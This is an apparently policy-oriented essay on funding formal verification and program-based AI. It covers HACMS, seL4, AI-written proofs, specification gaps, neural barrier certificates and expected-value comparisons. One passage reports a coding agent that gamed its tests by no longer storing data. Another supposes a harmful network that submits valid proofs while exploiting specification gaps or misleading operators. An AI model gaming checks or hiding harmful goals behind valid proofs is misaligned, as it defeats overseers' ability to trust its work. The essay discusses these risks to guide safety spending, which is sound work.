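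Open release lets a water company obtain a proof checker and lets outside experts inspect it for faults. The case for openness is strong for a verified firewall or a database of proofs, but much weaker for a new way to find programs efficiently, because nobody can take back a release once its effects are clear.

Funders could also pay for verification and leave program search to others. A proof checker resembles interval arithmetic, since it makes an existing program more trustworthy without making it do anything new, while a general method for finding programs is more like probability theory. But funding verification can still speed up capabilities, because a checker is also a source of training rewards. Meituan's stricter checker catches false proofs, but it also gives a better training signal to any company that adopts it, and Meituan has published the code.

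Some verification work does much less to speed up AI capabilities. Interfaces that help people spot a bad specification, and experiments on how often reviewers catch planted faults, produce little training data. A funder could also publish the finished specification and proof for one town's water controls while keeping private the thousands of practice problems used to train the model that wrote them.

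## What the work is worth if neural networks stay dominant

AI companies probably won't give up neural networks, so a funder needs to know how much of the research on program-based AI would still be useful. A proof about a town's water controls is useful whether or not companies keep using neural networks. Most of the work that adds something to a network would also keep its value, but work meant to replace the network would lose most of its value.

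| Line of work | Its use if networks dominate | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software and hardware | Networks write, run on and attack ordinary software | Most of it, perhaps more than before |
| Specification tools | People state what network-written software must do | Most of it, and rising as proofs get cheaper |
| Checked outputs | A small program tests a network's answer before anyone uses it | High where a computer can check the answer |
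| Run-time gatekeepers | Ordinary code blocks forbidden actions | High for actions that a rule can describe |
| Certificates for neural controllers | Engineers prove that a trained network keeps a machine in safe states | All of it |
| Specialised languages for program search | Language models write ordinary code instead | Little |
| Perception without networks | Networks read images better | Little |

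Outputs that a program checks need the least explanation. When a network plans the pump's running times for the week, a short program can simulate the plan hour by hour and reject it if the tank would run dry, so the town has to trust the simulation but not the network.

DreamCoder needed a compact programming language because its search would otherwise have taken longer than the age of the universe. A language model trained on a huge amount of Python doesn't have that problem, so inventing such languages is now much less useful. Languages for stating requirements are an exception. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system in which language models translate the prose that defines a network protocol into a formal description of its data format. A verified compiler then turns the description into a program that reads the format safely. 3DGen has produced such programs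 for 20 standard formats.

Rule-based perception would not stay useful in the same way. Once a network reads the pump's dial gauge better than hand-written rules can, the rules are useful only as a check on the network's reading, and a second gauge would be a better check.

### Attacks on verified software

The best evidence that proofs stop attackers comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme on software for military vehicles. The programme began with professional hackers spending six weeks attacking several ordinary vehicles, including a quadcopter (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). They learned to connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves.

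Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it had no memory errors, which are faults that let an attacker read or overwrite data the program should never touch. They also proved that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message that reached it eventually took effect. The hackers got six more weeks, with the source code and all the design documents, and failed to break in.

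The next phase was closer to the situation with AI, because part of the software was untrusted. The researchers installed an ordinary Linux system with a camera application next to the verified flight code, and used seL4, the verified operating-system core, to keep the two apart. They gave the hackers full administrator control of the Linux side. In one test, the hackers attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying, and destroyed the camera application but couldn't affect the flight. Boeing set up a helicopter the same way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

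The separation would still hold if a neural network replaced the camera application, because the proof assumes nothing about the software on the other side. But the separation wouldn't help if the network were allowed to send destinations to the flight code, since the network could send a bad one. In the final phase the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides any behaviour that would take the aircraft outside a set area. A run-time gatekeeper like this would still be useful around a network.

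HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. Jamming could still block messages. Testing of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, suggests how much such assumptions matter. A tool that generates random test programs found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

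These proofs took a lot of work. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and verifying it took 20 more, with 11 spent on the proof and nine on better tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines for roughly 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommended verifying only the pieces that other software relies on, such as operating-system cores, compilers and cryptography. They also advised against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together.

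### Proofs that AI writes

AI has since made that second piece of advice look out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs are needed because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software.

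The proofs began as fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned each test into a statement about every possible input up to a set size, Claude wrote a proof, and the small trusted core of a proof system called Rocq checked it. The work took a few weeks. The exact scope, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests:

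| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries | Code that those entry points never reach |
| Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
| The program compiled for a RISC-V processor | The same program compiled for other processors |
| One thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux | Faults that need several threads, or a real system that differs from the model |

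If one of these libraries decoded the pump's pressure readings and turned every 8.4 into 6.4, the proof could still hold, because a wrong number isn't a crash. But memory errors are among the faults attackers exploit most, so ruling them out is worth a lot even when the output might be wrong.

Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a security hole in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). According to the same report, the proofs are about 180 million lines long, which would take one person 450 years to read at 200 lines an hour. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, but people still have to read the statements that Claude proved and the models of Linux and the processor.

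Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. A week after Anthropic's report, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Because the proof covers the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

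Benchmarks show the same rapid progress. The table lists the 2025 success rates that Tegmark reported from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark alongside results from 2026. The 2026 results come from different tasks, so comparing the columns doesn't measure a trend.

| Language | Program and proof from a specification, September 2025 | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 52 of 100 medium problems |
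| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs |
| Lean | 27% | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean proofs usually need more steps written out. This probably explains part of the gap between the languages in 2025, though the mix of problems also differed.

The 2026 Dafny result comes from *AxDafny* (2026), which tested programs written for hard programming-contest problems. The other two come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,007 contest problems with expert-reviewed specifications. When the benchmark appeared in May, the best model, GPT-5.5, could prove a given program correct on its first attempt only 14% of the time. Serbanuta and colleagues translated all the problems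 into Lean, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

Claude was allowed up to 40 tries at each theorem, though it usually needed only one, while GPT-5.5 had been limited to a single try. Claude could change only the proof, and an automated check rejected any submission that altered the theorem or relied on extra assumptions. The theorems are about short programs, far simpler than seL4, but proving them is clearly no longer the hard part.

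Writing specifications may now be harder than writing code. In May, GPT-5.5 turned a problem's description into correct code 92% of the time, but into a correct specification only 48% of the time. Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications written by experts, so they didn't test whether newer models write better ones.

### Saying what the software should do

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A language model usually picks the first reading without asking. A specification would state which result is wanted, but only the user knows whether the specification is right. He considers this the central bottleneck in making AI-written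 code reliable.

Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. Expert reviewers judged one AI-written specification to be strong. It was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and it required every element of the result to appear in both lists. An empty result always satisfies that requirement, even when the lists do have elements in common.

The same slip could harm the town's pumps. Suppose the water company wants a list of pumps that are due for service because they have run for more than 5,000 hours, and an engineer approves this specification:

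```
for every pump p in the result:  p.hours > 5000
```

An AI writes the following program and proves that it meets the specification:

```
def due_for_service(pumps):
    due = []
    for p in pumps:
        if p.hours <= 5000:
            break
        due.append(p)
    return due
```

The proof is sound, because the program adds a pump to the list only after checking its hours. But `break` ends the loop at the first pump that isn't due. If pump A has run for 6,200 hours, B for 3,000 and C for 5,400, the program returns only A. Pump C never gets serviced, even though the program passes verification.

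Lahiri's remedy is to test the specification before anyone writes the program. The tester takes an example with a known answer, changes the answer, and counts how many wrong versions the specification rejects. Three pumps can form eight different lists, if the order doesn't matter, and only the list of A and C is right. The specification rejects the four lists that contain B. It accepts the empty list, A alone and C alone, so three of the seven wrong answers get through. The corrected version says "if and only if":

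```
for every pump p:  p is in the result  if and only if  p.hours > 5000
```

It rejects all seven wrong lists, and the verifier would now reject the program with `break`.

The corrected specification may still be wrong. A research system called TiCoder finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and has the user judge those cases. Here the engineer might have to decide whether pump A belongs on the list if a mechanic serviced it 200 hours ago. If the engineer says no, then `hours` should have meant hours since the last service, and every proof so far was about the wrong quantity. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

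Nobody has shown that this works for large systems. Lahiri notes that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions, and that it isn't clear how to write specifications for programs that handle many events at once or for changes to existing code.

Reported success rates can hide these problems. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a newer model to rerun a published method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separately defined specification. The 1.9% figure comes from a strict measure that doesn't count useful requirements written directly into the program, and the original method was meant to rely on tests. Their own system always requires such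 a reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

A program can pass verification or testing and still fail a requirement so obvious that nobody wrote it down. *AxDafny* reports verified programs for 52 medium problems, but only six passed the contest's own tests. Another 44 were too slow and two used too much memory, because the specifications covered only the answer. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test.

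Easier proofs therefore shift the work to specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that having AI turn code into formal mathematics is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification, so they gain if customers agree that specifications need expert attention, but the benchmarks support their claim.

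### Certificates for neural controllers

Engineers can also prove things about a network's behaviour without turning it into a program. The usual tool is a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. Finding one may be hard, but checking it is much easier.

Suppose a small neural network sets the pump's speed, from 0 to 100, and sees only the pressure. At full speed the pump adds at most half a bar in each tenth of a second, and at lower speeds proportionally less. The engineers want the pressure never to pass 9 bar. They use a barrier function, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones:

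```
B(pressure) = 9 − pressure
```

They then have to prove one thing about a single step, that if B is at least zero now, it will be at least zero a tenth of a second later. If the pump starts in a safe state, it is then safe after one step, so also after two, and so on for as long as it runs. The condition puts a limit on the network's output:

```
speed  <=  200 × (9 − pressure)
```

Below 8.5 bar the limit is above 100, so any speed is safe. Above that, a verification tool can divide the pressures into narrow strips and calculate the highest speed the network could request anywhere in each one. The network's figures here are invented:

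| Pressure | Highest speed the network could request | Highest speed that is safe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 to 8.6 bar | 52 | 80 |
| 8.6 to 8.7 bar | 35 | 60 |
| 8.7 to 8.8 bar | 21 | 40 |
| 8.8 to 8.9 bar | 12 | 20 |
| 8.9 to 9.0 bar | 3 | 0 |

The last strip fails because the network may still run the pump slowly at 9 bar. The engineers can train the network on more examples from that range, or add a line of code that turns the motor off above 8.9 bar, then run the tool again.

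A person can write the barrier function for one pressure, but not for a power grid, so engineers train a second network to serve as the certificate and have a tool check it. Ammann counts these neural certificates among the methods that ARIA's toolkit should support, because the AI does the hard search and the checker stays small. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) covers barrier functions and two other common kinds of certificate. Lyapunov functions show that a system settles where it should, and contraction metrics show that it returns to its course after a disturbance.

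The check gets harder as the controller gets more inputs. If each of six inputs is divided into 50 strips, a tool that went through every combination would have 15.6 billion cases to check. Better tools avoid many of them, but this growth in cases is still the main obstacle. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead presents a way to check the certificate while the system is running.

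Certificates also need a trustworthy world model, like the half-bar rise above, so they suit pumps, aircraft and power grids but not chatbots.

### What a proof doesn't show about the AI that wrote it

A proof checker accepts a valid proof no matter who wrote it, so proofs are useful even when they come from AI that nobody trusts. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes ARIA's 2026 call on cybersecurity on this point: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". For the same reason, a valid proof is no evidence that the network that wrote it has good goals. A network that would sabotage a town's water supply if it could might submit the same proof as one that wouldn't.

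A long record of valid proofs isn't evidence that a network is harmless either. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a network has harmful goals, and that a harmful network and a harmless one would each pass the checker 99% of the time. After a thousand accepted proofs, the engineer's estimate should still be 10%. A harmful network that understood the set-up would have reason to submit valid proofs, because the checker would reject any others.

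Such a network could do damage in ways the proof doesn't cover. It could draft a specification with a gap like the one in the service list, then write a program that exploits it. It might also answer the operators' questions and advise them to ignore an alarm, and no proof about the pump's controller would cover that advice.

Proofs about the software that runs neural networks have the same limit. Keystone, an ARIA-funded project that includes researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to verify this software. The target is unusually well defined, because a language model's next word depends on its weights and the preceding text through an exact formula. Verification is difficult because fast software takes many shortcuts, such as reusing earlier results and processing many requests together. A proof that these shortcuts never change the outcome would rule out some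 bugs, but the verified software would run a network with harmful goals just as faithfully.

Verified software can still limit what a harmful network can do, as seL4 limited the hackers on the Linux side. This is partly why *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda, noting that AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. Finding out what a network is trying to do takes other methods, such as interpretability.

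### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose a funder has £20 million and three options. It can try to shift the industry to program-based AI, build hybrids in which a network writes programs that replace networks in particular jobs, or build verification tools that work with any AI. A rough comparison multiplies three numbers:

```
expected value = chance of success
                 × chance that it would not have happened anyway
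                 × value if it succeeds
```

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and value is measured in arbitrary points. They exclude capability spillover, which would probably count most against the hybrids.

| Bet | Chance of success | Would not have happened anyway | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the paradigm | 0.5% | 90% | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Build hybrids | 15% | 40% | 80 | 4.8 |
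| Build verification tools | 60% | 30% | 40 | 7.2 |

The tools come out ahead here, but changing any one of three assumptions would put a different bet first:

| Change | Paradigm | Hybrids | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paradigm bet has a 1% chance of success, not 0.5% | 9.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Only 15% of the tools' benefit depends on the grant, not 30% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| The tools are worth 15 points, not 40 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

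The paradigm bet is worth more than the tools once its chance of success passes 0.8%. Nobody can measure the difference between 0.5% and 0.8%, so someone who cares mostly about the largest possible gain can always find numbers that favour the bet. Past attempts suggest a lower chance. Japan spent about $417 million on logic-programming computers and Safeguarded AI had £59 million, and neither changed what the leading developers build. At a more believable 0.05%, the bet is worth 0.45 points.

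The value of the tools depends on which danger the funder has in mind. If the danger is criminals or hostile governments breaking into water systems, verified software addresses the problem directly. If it is a powerful AI with harmful goals, verified software helps contain the AI but doesn't change its goals, and 15 points may be closer to the right figure than 40.

The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to whether the tools would have appeared anyway. Anthropic, Theorem, Zellic, and Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic all published major results in October, and companies now compete to sell proofs. A grant for better proof-writing AI might have a 90% chance of success, but if only 5% of the benefit depended on the grant, it would be worth 1.8 points.

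Tools that help people write and check specifications are worth 9.6 points if they have a 40% chance of success and 60% of the benefit depends on the grant. That is more than any bet in the first table. Lahiri calls for sustained investment in this area, partly because verification tools can't check a program until someone supplies a specification.

A funder could also pay for proofs about particular software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk choice, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. The plan matters because a company that publishes a proof has little reason to replace the old software at a town's waterworks.
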